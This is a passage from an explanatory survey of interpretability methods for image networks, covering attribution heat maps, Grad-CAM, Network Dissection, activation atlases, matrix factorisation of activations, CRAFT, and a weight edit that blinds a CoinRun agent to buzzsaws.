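This grid's main weakness is that it blends features. If one position on the dog's head activates channels for an ear, fur and a snout, the picture for that position mixes all three, and the reader can't tell which channel supplied which part.

A list of channels separates the features but doesn't show whether the floppy ear was on the dog's head or elsewhere. The article's interface partly solves this by showing a heat map of a channel's activations when the reader hovers over its picture. The reader can see locations for only one channel at a time, so comparing hundreds of channels is still slow.

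Showing all positions at once takes less computation with colours. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reduces the activation vectors of a ViT-B model to their first three principal components and displays these as red, green and blue. On natural images, the sign of the first component alone roughly separated the main object from the background. But the display keeps only three of the 768 numbers at each position, and the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that interest the reader.

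*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that outliers like those in DINOv2 can take up much of the three-colour display, making the map look spatially poor even though the other positions contain good local information. To correct this, the paper averages the activations with a slightly blurred copy before choosing the three directions. Blurring makes the features look more detailed, which the paper treats as a warning about how much such pictures depend on the processing.

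### Ranking positions and channels by their effect

A strong activation doesn't necessarily affect the label. Grass behind the dog may excite a channel strongly and still contribute nothing to the score for "Labrador retriever". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates each neuron's effect by linear attribution. If y is the class score before the softmax and h(i, j, c) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j, then

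attribution of the neuron = h(i, j, c) · ∂y/∂h(i, j, c)

The derivative is how fast the score rises as the activation increases. We can rank positions by adding up the attributions of all channels at each position, and rank channels by adding up each channel's attributions over all positions. A toy layer with two positions and two channels shows what each sum leaves out. Each cell gives an activation multiplied by its derivative.

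| | Floppy ear | Pointed ear | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × (−3) = −6 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × (−3) = 0 | 2 |
| Total for the channel | 8 | −6 | 2 |

A heat map of the positions would leave position 1 blank, even though it has the strongest evidence both for and against the label. The channel totals show this conflict, but not that it happens at a single position.

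The same formula works for any output, so the article computes each position's attribution to all 1,000 classes and compresses the results into colours. It also applies the formula between hidden layers to show which channels in an earlier layer support a chosen channel in a later one.

InceptionV1's max pooling makes the derivatives noisy, because only the largest activation in each window affects the result. With activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the first gets the whole derivative. The article instead divides the derivative in proportion to the activations, giving shares of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. It also cancels the checkerboard patterns that strides leave. Its position maps are therefore smoother than the network's true derivatives.

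Linear attribution can be wrong when activations interact. Suppose the score is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. Each then has an attribution of 1, so the attributions total 2 although the score is 1. If the two activations rose from zero one after the other, the second would get all the credit. The researchers acknowledge this dependence on the path, but argue that the problem is small between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear, and that attributions from high-level features to the output are more consistent than attributions from pixels. They base the second claim on experience with their own displays and give no measurements for it.

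### Why heat maps from deep layers are coarse

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, linear attribution is exact for the last grid (apart from a constant in each score). Such a network averages each channel and multiplies the average by a class weight w(c), so the order of the sums doesn't matter. The network could equally well compute a class score at every position and average those:

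M(i, j) = Σ over c of w(c) · h(i, j, c)

This map M is the class activation map that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was brightest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended class activation maps to networks that don't end in average pooling. It replaces w(c) with the derivative of the class score, averaged over all positions of channel c, and sets negative values in the finished map to zero. For a network that ends in average pooling, the weights are the same as in a class activation map. In other networks, averaging the derivatives can hide a channel whose effect depends on its position. For example, if a channel has an activation of 4 at each of two positions, with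 derivatives of 1 and −1, linear attribution gives 4 and −4. The average derivative is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight at either position.

An advantage of Grad-CAM is that it works on the original network. For class activation mapping, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of VGG-16, which raised its top-1 classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. The two methods located objects about equally well. Grad-CAM had a lower localisation error when only the most likely class was counted (56.5% against 57.2%), but class activation mapping had a lower error with five guesses per image (45.1% against 46.4%).

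Both maps have one value per position. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a Grad-CAM map has the resolution of the chosen layer, and software enlarges it to match the photograph. On a 224-pixel image, one cell of a 7 × 7 map spans 32 × 32 pixels, and one cell of a 14 × 14 map spans 16 × 16.

All 50,176 values in the enlarged map are calculated from the original 49. With bilinear interpolation, if one cell has a value of 8 and its neighbour has 0, the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between their centres are 6, 4 and 2. The slope is the same whether the dog ends 5 or 25 pixels from the first centre. The brightest point always falls on a cell's centre, so it can be in only 49 places. To draw a box around an object, Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of the map's maximum. In this example, the edge of the box would fall about 26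 pixels from the bright cell's centre wherever the dog ends.

Such a map can still show that evidence for "dog" lies on the left of the picture and evidence for "cat" on the right, if the animals are several cells apart. It can't separate two things within one cell or trace an outline. The evidence for a bright cell may also come from outside its square, because of the wide receptive fields, padding and outliers described earlier.

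An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its channels are less specific to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was much worse at separating classes when applied to shallower layers of a ResNet. Maps of the derivative for each pixel have full resolution, but they tend to be noisy, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" can look almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the enlarged heat map by a pixel map. For a tiger cat, the product shows the stripes, eyes and pointed ears in the region that supports the class. The fine lines come from the pixel map, so they aren't evidence that the deep layer stores the stripes at that resolution.

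Zhou and colleagues also tried a finer grid. They removed GoogLeNet's layers after inception (4e), which left a 14 × 14 grid, then added one convolution and trained the network further. With five guesses per image, localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, which agrees with the results for dilated networks, but they also changed the network's final layers. With max pooling in place of average pooling, localisation error was higher, at 45.3%, probably because one part of an object can produce a high maximum, but a high average requires several parts.

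### Labelling channels automatically

Enlarged maps can also help to label channels without anyone looking at pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each channel's map with images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The collection, called Broden, has well over a thousand such concepts. For each channel, the method works as follows:

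1. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
4. Compute the intersection over union of the marked pixels and the concept's pixels, with both areas totalled over the whole collection.

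If the result exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept. A channel that exceeds 0.04 for several concepts gets the label of the highest-scoring one.

A coarse grid limits the possible score, so the threshold of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. On a 7 × 7 grid, 0.5% of the positions is about one cell in every four images. Suppose a channel always marks one 32 × 32 square inside the sky, and the sky covers 20,000 pixels. The score is only 1,024 / 20,000, or 0.05, even though every marked pixel is sky. If the channel marks a square that contains a whole lamp of 400 pixels, the score is 400 / 1,024, or 0.39. The score therefore depends on an object's size as well as on how reliably the channel detects it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

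In Network Dissection, raters judged whether labels described the image regions that most strongly activated each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Among channels that people had already found interpretable, the raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the labels that people had written. Part of the gap arises because Broden, the collection of labelled images that supplies the automatic labels, has few words for the simple patterns in early layers. A channel that detects something outside Broden can't get a correct label.

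The same method can test whether channels are a sensible way to divide the cube. Earlier research had found single units no more interpretable than random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation is reversible and loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer paper from 2017, also concludes that units are more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary directions. Training has therefore aligned many channels with things people can name, which partly justifies showing a layer as a list of channels. The comparison was with random directions, though, so other directions might be more interpretable still.

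### Building an activation atlas

A display of one photograph may show mostly what is peculiar to that photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* instead summarises what a layer of InceptionV1 does over a million images:

1. Run a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network, and keep the activation vector from one random position in each, avoiding the edges of the grid.
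2. Arrange the vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over this arrangement and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimise an image for each average.

Neighbouring cells in the atlas contain similar activation vectors, and their positions don't correspond to positions in a photograph. The size of each picture can show how many vectors its cell contains. The researchers also average the linear attributions of the vectors in a cell and label the cell with the class that the average supports most.

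In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads lie in one corner. Fur and the backs of animals are further down, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, sand and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. The class labels show which things the layer does not yet separate. Among the water cells, "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" are mixed with "starfish" and "stingray", so the layer represents lakes and oceans in much the same way.

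Atlases of successive layers show such distinctions developing. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a vague mammal-like area in mixed4a, and by mixed4b people and animals have separated. The cells that support "cabbage" show generic textures in mixed3b, leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. Features also combine across layers, as sand and water do between mixed4c and mixed5b. This may be partly because receptive fields are larger in mixed5b, so a single position is more likely to cover both.

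To study one class, the researchers fade out the cells that don't support it. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, the remaining cells show windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the main difference between the two classes at this layer is the surrounding water and buildings.

### The baseball and the great white shark

The researchers also built atlases from only the activation vectors that support a chosen class or pair of classes. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled a baseball. The corresponding cell in mixed5b supported various kinds of ball, with "baseball" first. They suspected that the network used the same feature for the red stitching of a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

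To test this, they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top label became "baseball". In a similar comparison, the feature that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" looked round and metallic and also supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use its locomotive feature to recognise air tanks.

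They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about half. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan made the network call it a wok 45% of the time, and that some other patches succeeded in as many as 93% of cases.

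A patch can also change the label just by covering the original object, so the researchers compared each one with a patch of random noise. The success rates still don't measure how reliable atlases are in general, because the researchers chose comparisons that looked promising in one network, and they stress that many comparisons give no useful patch. Computer-optimised patches also fool networks far more reliably. But people made the atlas-based patches by looking at an atlas, forming a hypothesis and predicting how the network would respond to a changed photograph. A successful prediction of this kind is much better evidence than a picture that merely looks plausible.

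### What an atlas leaves out

Taking one position per photograph loses the layout of every image. An atlas may contain a picture of an eye and a picture of a snout, but it can't show whether they occur together or which is above the other. It also shows only the combinations of channels found in its sample, which gives little idea of how channels might combine in new ways.

Sampling can miss small, rare features. If a feature occurs in one photograph in 10,000 and occupies a single position of a 14 × 14 grid, 100 of the million photographs contain it. Each has roughly a one in 196 chance of contributing that position, so the expected number of sampled vectors containing the feature is about 0.5. The researchers found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but this presumably applies to the common features that dominate an atlas.

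Averaging the vectors in a cell can hide rare features. If a cell contains 990 vectors for plain fur and 10 for fur with whiskers, the whiskered fur makes up 1% of the average and is unlikely to show in the picture. An average can also be unlike anything in the sample. If half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and the other half are (0, 10), the average is (5, 5), which no photograph produced. A finer grid reduces both problems but gives the reader more pictures to look at.

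Distances between cells are unreliable as well. UMAP preserves some local structure, but no flat map can preserve all distances between vectors of 512 numbers. The researchers traced smooth paths through the atlas, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but noted that they don't know how these paths run in the original space. Changing UMAP's settings or using a similar algorithm, t-SNE, can change the layout. Each layer also gets its own layout, so readers must match regions across layers by eye.

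Clustering the vectors directly, with an algorithm such as k-means, would avoid flattening them first. The researchers tried several such algorithms and subjectively judged the resulting pictures less interpretable, but they leave open which approach is better.

### Counting channels over whole classes

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, object that atlases depend on random samples and ignore the connections between layers. Their system covers InceptionV1 and all 1.2 million ImageNet training images. For each image, it takes the highest activation of every channel and scales these maxima to add up to 1 within a layer. It then selects the strongest channels until they account for 3% of the total, which would be 15 channels if 500 were equally strong, but only two if the strongest had 2% and the next had 1%. A channel's importance for a class is the number of that class's images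 for which it is selected.

To link two layers, Summit splits a convolution into small maps, one for each input channel's contribution, and takes the highest value in each map. For every output channel, it records the five input channels with the highest values and counts how often each one occurs across the images in the class. These counts are the connection strengths in a graph whose nodes are channels. Summit then uses PageRank, which ranks a node by the strength of its connections to other important nodes, to select a small part of the graph to display, with optimised images and example photographs for the channels.

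For "tench", a yellow-brown fish, the graph included a channel for hands holding a fish, with strong inputs from channels for scales, people and fish. The network had apparently learned to associate tench with hands because people often hold the fish up for the camera. Pasting in or hiding a pair of hands, as in the baseball test, would show how much the label depends on them.

Summit uses every image, so it can't miss a feature by chance, but it discards position because a channel's maximum is the same wherever it occurs. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because it measures how strongly a feature is present rather than how many places it occupies. Using the maximum also tends to leave out inhibition, because an input that mostly lowers another channel's activation has a low maximum and will rarely be among the five.

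### An atlas for tissue images

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied atlases to a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. They arranged the activations with t-SNE and used grids of 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells. For each cell, they searched for an image whose activations matched the cell's average activations. Most of their atlases came from layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers had mainly simple features and later ones gave more fragmented atlases.

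Four pathologists then assigned a class to each picture. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With nine types of colorectal tissue, agreement was 0.75 for real images, 0.58 for atlas pictures and 0.31 for images optimised for a class score. One possible reason the pathologists agreed more on the atlas pictures than on the class-score images is that each atlas picture starts from activations that real tissue produced.

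For atlases of different cancers, agreement was 0.82 with broad groups but only 0.11 with fine subtypes. Gustav and colleagues found that how well an atlas separated classes closely followed how much the pathologists agreed on real images, and concluded that much of the confusion reflects real similarity between the tissues. However, four people can give a picture the same wrong label, so their agreement does not measure accuracy.

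## Factorisation: summarising a layer in a few groups of channels and positions

A display by position blends the features at each place, and a list of channels doesn't show where the features are. Both also show related items separately. On a photograph of a dog, dozens of channels may respond to the same patch of fur, and the reader has to notice that their maps look alike. Factorisation combines channels and positions that are active together into a few groups, each with a map of where it is active and a list of weights for the channels it involves.

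### Two small tables in place of the cube

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations of a single photograph. The first step flattens the cube by writing its activation vectors one below another. InceptionV1's mixed4d layer then becomes a table A with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. NMF approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

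A ≈ S · P

S has a row for each position and a column for each group. P has a row for each group and a column for each channel. In a toy layer with three positions and three channels, A could be:

| Position | Ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Edge of the dog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Two groups reproduce it exactly. The dog group has channel weights (1, 2, 0) and strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The grass group has channel weights (0, 0, 3) and strengths 0, 1 and 2. At the edge of the dog, the sum is 1 · (1, 2, 0) + 1 · (0, 0, 3) = (1, 2, 3), so the display can separate two features that share a position.

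Real activations don't fit exactly, so the algorithm looks for the tables that minimise the sum of squared errors:

‖A − S · P‖², with no negative number in S or P

With six groups, mixed4d's 103,488 activations become 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original count. Each column of S can be reshaped into a 14 × 14 heat map, and each row of P is a direction in activation space, for which an optimised image can be made in the usual way, so the reader sees the whole layer as six maps and six images.

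### Finding the groups

A common algorithm starts with random positive numbers in both tables and alternates two multiplicative updates:

S ← S × (A · Pᵀ) / (S · P · Pᵀ)

P ← P × (Sᵀ · A) / (Sᵀ · S · P)

Here × and / work entry by entry. The top of each fraction comes from the true activations and the bottom from the current approximation, so an entry grows where the approximation is too low and shrinks where it is too high.

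Suppose two positions have activations (4, 2) and (2, 1), and we want one group. We start with strengths of 1 at both positions and channel weights (1, 1). For the first position, the top of the fraction is 4 + 2 = 6 and the bottom is 1 + 1 = 2, so its strength becomes 3. The second position gets 3 / 2 = 1.5. The approximation is now (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and the squared error has fallen from 11 to 2.5. The other update changes the channel weights to (4/3, 2/3), which reproduces the original activations exactly. With several groups and noisy activations, the algorithm needs many rounds.

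The updates only multiply entries by non-negative ratios, so no entry can become negative. They never increase the error, but they can stop short of the best solution, and different random starts can lead to different groups.

Even a perfect fit may not be unique. If two positions have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), the groups (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce both, and so do the groups (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both features occur at both positions if we use the first pair, whereas each position has a feature of its own if we use the second. We can't tell from the activations alone which description is right. The scale of a group is also arbitrary, because doubling its map and halving its channel weights leaves their product unchanged. So unless the display fixes the scale, a cell's brightness can only be compared with that of other cells in the same group.

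### Why the numbers must not be negative

After a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive, so a sum of non-negative groups is a natural description. Principal component analysis (PCA) also allows negative values. It gives the smallest possible squared error for a given number of components, but partly by letting components cancel each other. For example, it could write the activations (5, 1) at one position as 3 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1), and (1, 5) at another as 3 · (1, 1) − 2 · (1, −1). The component (1, −1) then has a positive weight at the first position and a negative weight at the second, which is hard to picture. NMF can only add, so no group can cancel the activation that another contributes.

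Requiring the factors to be non-negative loses some accuracy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that groups from NMF represent the activations less efficiently than groups found without this restriction, but seem more independent and meaningful. The second point is the impression of people who used both methods, and later work, described below, tested it.

The restriction also means that standard NMF can't be applied directly to vision transformers, because their activations can be negative. A variant called semi-NMF allows negative channel weights but keeps the strengths non-negative.

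### What a handful of groups leaves out

The user has to choose the number of groups. Minimising the error isn't a useful way to choose it, because the best achievable error never rises when a group is added. With 196 groups, mixed4d would have one group per position and no error, but the reader would have as much to read as before the factorisation.

The residual, A − S · P, is the part of the layer that the groups don't reproduce. NMF squares the errors, which gives strong activations more weight in the fit. A 10% error on an activation of 20 adds 4 to the total squared error, while leaving out an activation of 1 completely adds only 1. The summary can therefore omit a weak channel even if the class score depends on it.

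Each group also has a single set of channel weights for the whole image. If a fur channel is active with an ear channel on the dog's head and with a leg channel lower down, one group can't represent both combinations.

The flattening discards the arrangement of the positions. If we shuffled the rows of A, factorised it and then unshuffled the rows of S, the maps would come out the same. NMF takes no account of which cells are neighbours, so it can't distinguish an eye above a snout from an eye below one. One advantage is that a compact blob in a map must come from the activations, because the factorisation doesn't impose that shape. Neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields, though, so we should expect some smoothness whatever the group represents.

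Groups made for one photograph describe only that photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for every image and warns against reusing old ones.

### Factoring gradients and attributions, and linking layers

The table A can hold gradients of a class score or attributions (activation times gradient) instead of activations. Factoring activations shows what the network detected, factoring gradients shows what would change the score, and factoring attributions shows what produced the score the network gave. A strong grass group might dominate the activations but disappear from the attributions.

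NMF requires non-negative input, but gradients and attributions can be negative. One solution is to put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. For example, a position with an attribution of 6 from a floppy-ear channel and −6 from a pointed-ear channel becomes two rows, (6, 0) for the evidence in favour and (0, 6) for the evidence against.

We can also factor the activations first and then compute each group's attribution, by multiplying the group's share of every activation by the gradient there and adding up the products. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, six groups from mixed4d had the following attributions, ordered from left to right by where their maps peak.

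| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.7 | 3.8 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Tiger cat | −0.5 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The two leftmost groups provide most of the support for "Labrador retriever", and the two rightmost support "tiger cat" and count against the retriever. Group 4 supports both classes equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

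Groups made separately for two layers may not fit together. An earlier layer might have one fur group, while a later layer has a head group and a body group that both draw on it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore splits each activation in the earlier layer in proportion to its attributions to the later groups, ignoring their signs. If a fur activation of 6 has attributions of 2 to the head group and 1 to the body group, it becomes two entries, 4 and 2, in separate columns. Factoring this wider table tends to produce one fur group for the head and another for the body. Adding the duplicated columns together afterwards restores ordinary channel weights. The researchers are not confident that this is the best way to define compatibility.

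### The same groups for many photographs

To compare images, one can stack their tables and factorise them together. The images then share the same channel weights, but each gets its own maps. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, did this with the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. With five groups, their program took less than a millisecond per image.

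For a set of photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of her body. Two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. The groups tracked her legs across different poses. Other sets showed pyramids and the Taj Mahal. These are not ImageNet classes, but the groups still matched recognisable parts, such as the dome. The smallest set had five photographs.

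Collins and colleagues measured how well one group outlines the main object in five sets of photographs, using intersection over union, in percent. The refined version adjusts the outline to follow edges in the photograph. The last column gives the best result they list for three earlier methods, one of which learned from labelled outlines.

| Set | One group | One group, refined | Best earlier method |
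|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

They describe the results as comparable with those of earlier methods, which is true for the elephants and the pyramids but overstates the results for the other three sets. Refinement improved the results in every set by using information from the photograph, as image-guided upsamplers do.

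The scoring puts small parts at a further disadvantage. To turn a map into an outline, the method keeps the brightest quarter of all pixels in the set. If a part covers 5% of the pixels, its best possible score is 5 / 25, or 20%. One group consistently matched the wheels of aeroplanes but still scored badly. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the maps.

On a harder collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, they drew a box around the object common to all the images of a class. With one group per class and the same overlap threshold as in the tests of dilated networks, 42.9% of the boxes were correct, or 43.5% with refinement, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. Before refinement, the results ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs. A single group captures whatever the images have most strongly in common, which may be the background.

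Overlap with labelled parts was usually highest with three to five groups. This number depends on the labels as much as on the network. On motorbikes, two groups divided the wheel into top and bottom, but the labels had only "wheel", so the finer division did not improve the score. With four groups, one covered people, who appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs. Scores also varied with the random start and were distinctly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks.

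### NMF against PCA and clustering

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested whether NMF's reputation is justified. Their framework, ICE, factorises the last grid of a network, using training images of one class at a time. It can then run the rest of the network on S · P instead of the true activations, which shows how much the summary has lost.

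In a network that ends with average pooling and a linear layer, the class score splits into contributions from the groups. Each contribution is the group's average strength times its weight for the class. In the toy layer with the dog and the lawn, both groups have an average strength of 1. If the class weights for ear, fur and grass are 2, 1 and −1, the dog group contributes 1 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 4 and the grass group contributes 3 · (−1) = −3. The score is 4 − 3 = 1, the same as the score computed from the averaged channels. With real activations, the residual also contributes to the score, and the groups don't explain that part.

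Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and with k-means clustering, which assigns each position to one cluster and replaces its activation vector with the cluster's average. They tested each method with 5 to 50 groups, using ResNet-50 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. PCA reproduced the network's outputs best and k-means worst. NMF was close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of groups grew. With 30 or more groups, replacing the activations with the PCA or NMF summary lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%. The network had to choose among only five candidate classes in this test, which is easier than ordinary classification.

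They then tested whether people could recognise the groups. Each of 157 participants saw an image with one group's region highlighted, and chose which of five groups it belonged to, with each group illustrated by five example images. The analysis excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
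| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three comparisons, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, people who saw PCA components were as confident as those who saw NMF groups (78% in both cases) but were correct about half as often. The trial used only images in which the chosen group was strongly active, so it shows how recognisable the groups are at their clearest.

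Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how the methods work. PCA measures activations relative to their average, so some of its directions point towards negative activations. K-means groups points that are close together, so it may put (1, 1) and (4, 4) in separate clusters even though they are weak and strong versions of the same mixture. NMF needs only one group for both. This explanation fits the results, but they illustrate it with a sketch of two features and did not test it separately.

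### CRAFT: factoring crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises crops of images instead of single positions. To explain a class, it collects the images that the network assigns to that class, including those assigned wrongly. It cuts out crops, enlarges each to full size and runs it through the network. In a convolutional network, global average pooling then reduces each crop to one number per channel. The table A has one row per crop, and NMF with 25 groups gives each crop a strength for each group. For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, the groups seemed to show the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

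Fel and colleagues argue that factoring positions, as ICE does, yields groups tied to a place, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. But the algorithm doesn't use the location each row of A came from, so two positions with the same activation vector get the same strengths. The problem can arise only if the activation vectors differ with position, which padding and striped kernels make possible.

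#### Getting the location back

Pooling discards the grid positions, so CRAFT's group strengths cannot be reshaped into a map. CRAFT recovers location by measuring how a group's strength depends on the image. For a new photograph, it keeps the channel weights fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best fit the pooled activations. Any attribution method can then be applied to a strength as it would be to a class score. For example, one can cover part of the photograph and measure how far the strength falls, or use derivatives, as Grad-CAM does.

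With only one group, a formula gives the best strength. If the group's channel weights are (3, 4), the best strength for activations (a₁, a₂) is (3a₁ + 4a₂) / 25, so its derivatives are 0.12 and 0.16. With several groups, the strengths come from a search, so finding their derivatives takes an extra step. The best strengths still satisfy a known set of equations, and implicit differentiation uses these to calculate how the strengths change when the activations change slightly, without retracing the search. If the search holds a strength at zero, a small change in the activations usually leaves it there, in which case its derivative is zero.

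A Grad-CAM map made this way is as coarse as the layer it comes from. It shows which parts of the photograph affect the group's strength, and these can differ from the places where the group is active.

#### Splitting a group further

A group in a late layer may mix several things, because a classifier merges the features of a class in the layers near its output. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which such a group is strongest and factorises the activations of those crops in an earlier layer. A group for parachutes, for example, splits into several narrower ones. In trials, most participants thought a crop fitted the narrower group better than the original one.

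#### Ranking groups by their effect

A recognisable group may have no influence on the prediction. CRAFT measures influence with the total Sobol index. It multiplies each group's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score Y. Let Mᵢ be the random number for group i. The index is

(average variance of Y when only Mᵢ changes) / (variance of Y when all of them change)

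where the average runs over the settings of the other groups. If Y = 4M₁ + 2M₂, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If Y = M₁ · M₂, so that each group matters only when the other is present, both indices are 4/7, or 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts for both groups. A derivative at one point would miss such effects. The index has no sign, however, so a group that lowers the score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

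To test the ranking, Fel and colleagues deleted groups in order of importance and tracked the class score. They also ran the reverse test, starting with no groups and adding the most important first. They used 100,000 ImageNet images and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The score fell faster with deletion and rose faster with addition when they ranked groups by Sobol index rather than by TCAV, an earlier method based on derivatives. The same was true for components from PCA and two other factorisations.

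This is good evidence about the ranking but weaker evidence about the groups, because both rankings used the same groups and the Sobol index did better whichever factorisation produced them. Deleting a group also gives the later layers a mixture of activations that may not occur for any photograph. The test deletes groups only from the rebuilt activations, so it doesn't measure the effect of the residual.

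CRAFT can help find possible reasons for an error. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential groups seemed to show dirt and ski trousers. Fel and colleagues point out that dirt is common in images of the class "shovel" and that people shovelling snow typically wear ski trousers. Replacing the ground or the spacesuit in the photograph would directly test whether these features caused the error. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that some groups are hard to name, that readers may see what they expect, and that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique, although their results varied little between runs.

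### Editing a game-playing network

A stronger test of a group is to change the network's weights and predict how its behaviour will change. Researchers did this with a convolutional network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates every level at random. The network sees one frame of 64 × 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each action, and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level.

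The researchers studied the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they found features in the others much harder to interpret. They ran a few thousand frames through the network and factorised the attributions to the value rather than the activations, which brought out more relevant groups. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size. In the earlier example, where linear attribution gave a total of 2 for a score of 1, integrated gradients gives each of the two activations 0.5, for a correct total of 1.

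The groups represented buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and enemies or the player moving right. Most groups were almost entirely one channel, so here NMF mainly selected channels rather than combining them. On unusual frames, much of the attribution fell outside the groups, and the researchers showed this residual as an extra item.

The display helped explain particular mistakes. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin group. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the player, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw group.

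#### Blinding the network to buzzsaws

To remove a group with channel weights v, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that they ignore the direction v. The edited layer behaves as if each activation vector a were

a − v · (a · v) / ‖v‖²

With v = (1, 1), the activations (3, 1) become (1, −1), which has no component left along v. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

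| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw group removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw group made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures about as common as before. Removing the group for left-moving enemies also increased failures at right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence than a map that lights up on buzzsaws, because they show that the network uses the group to avoid buzzsaws.

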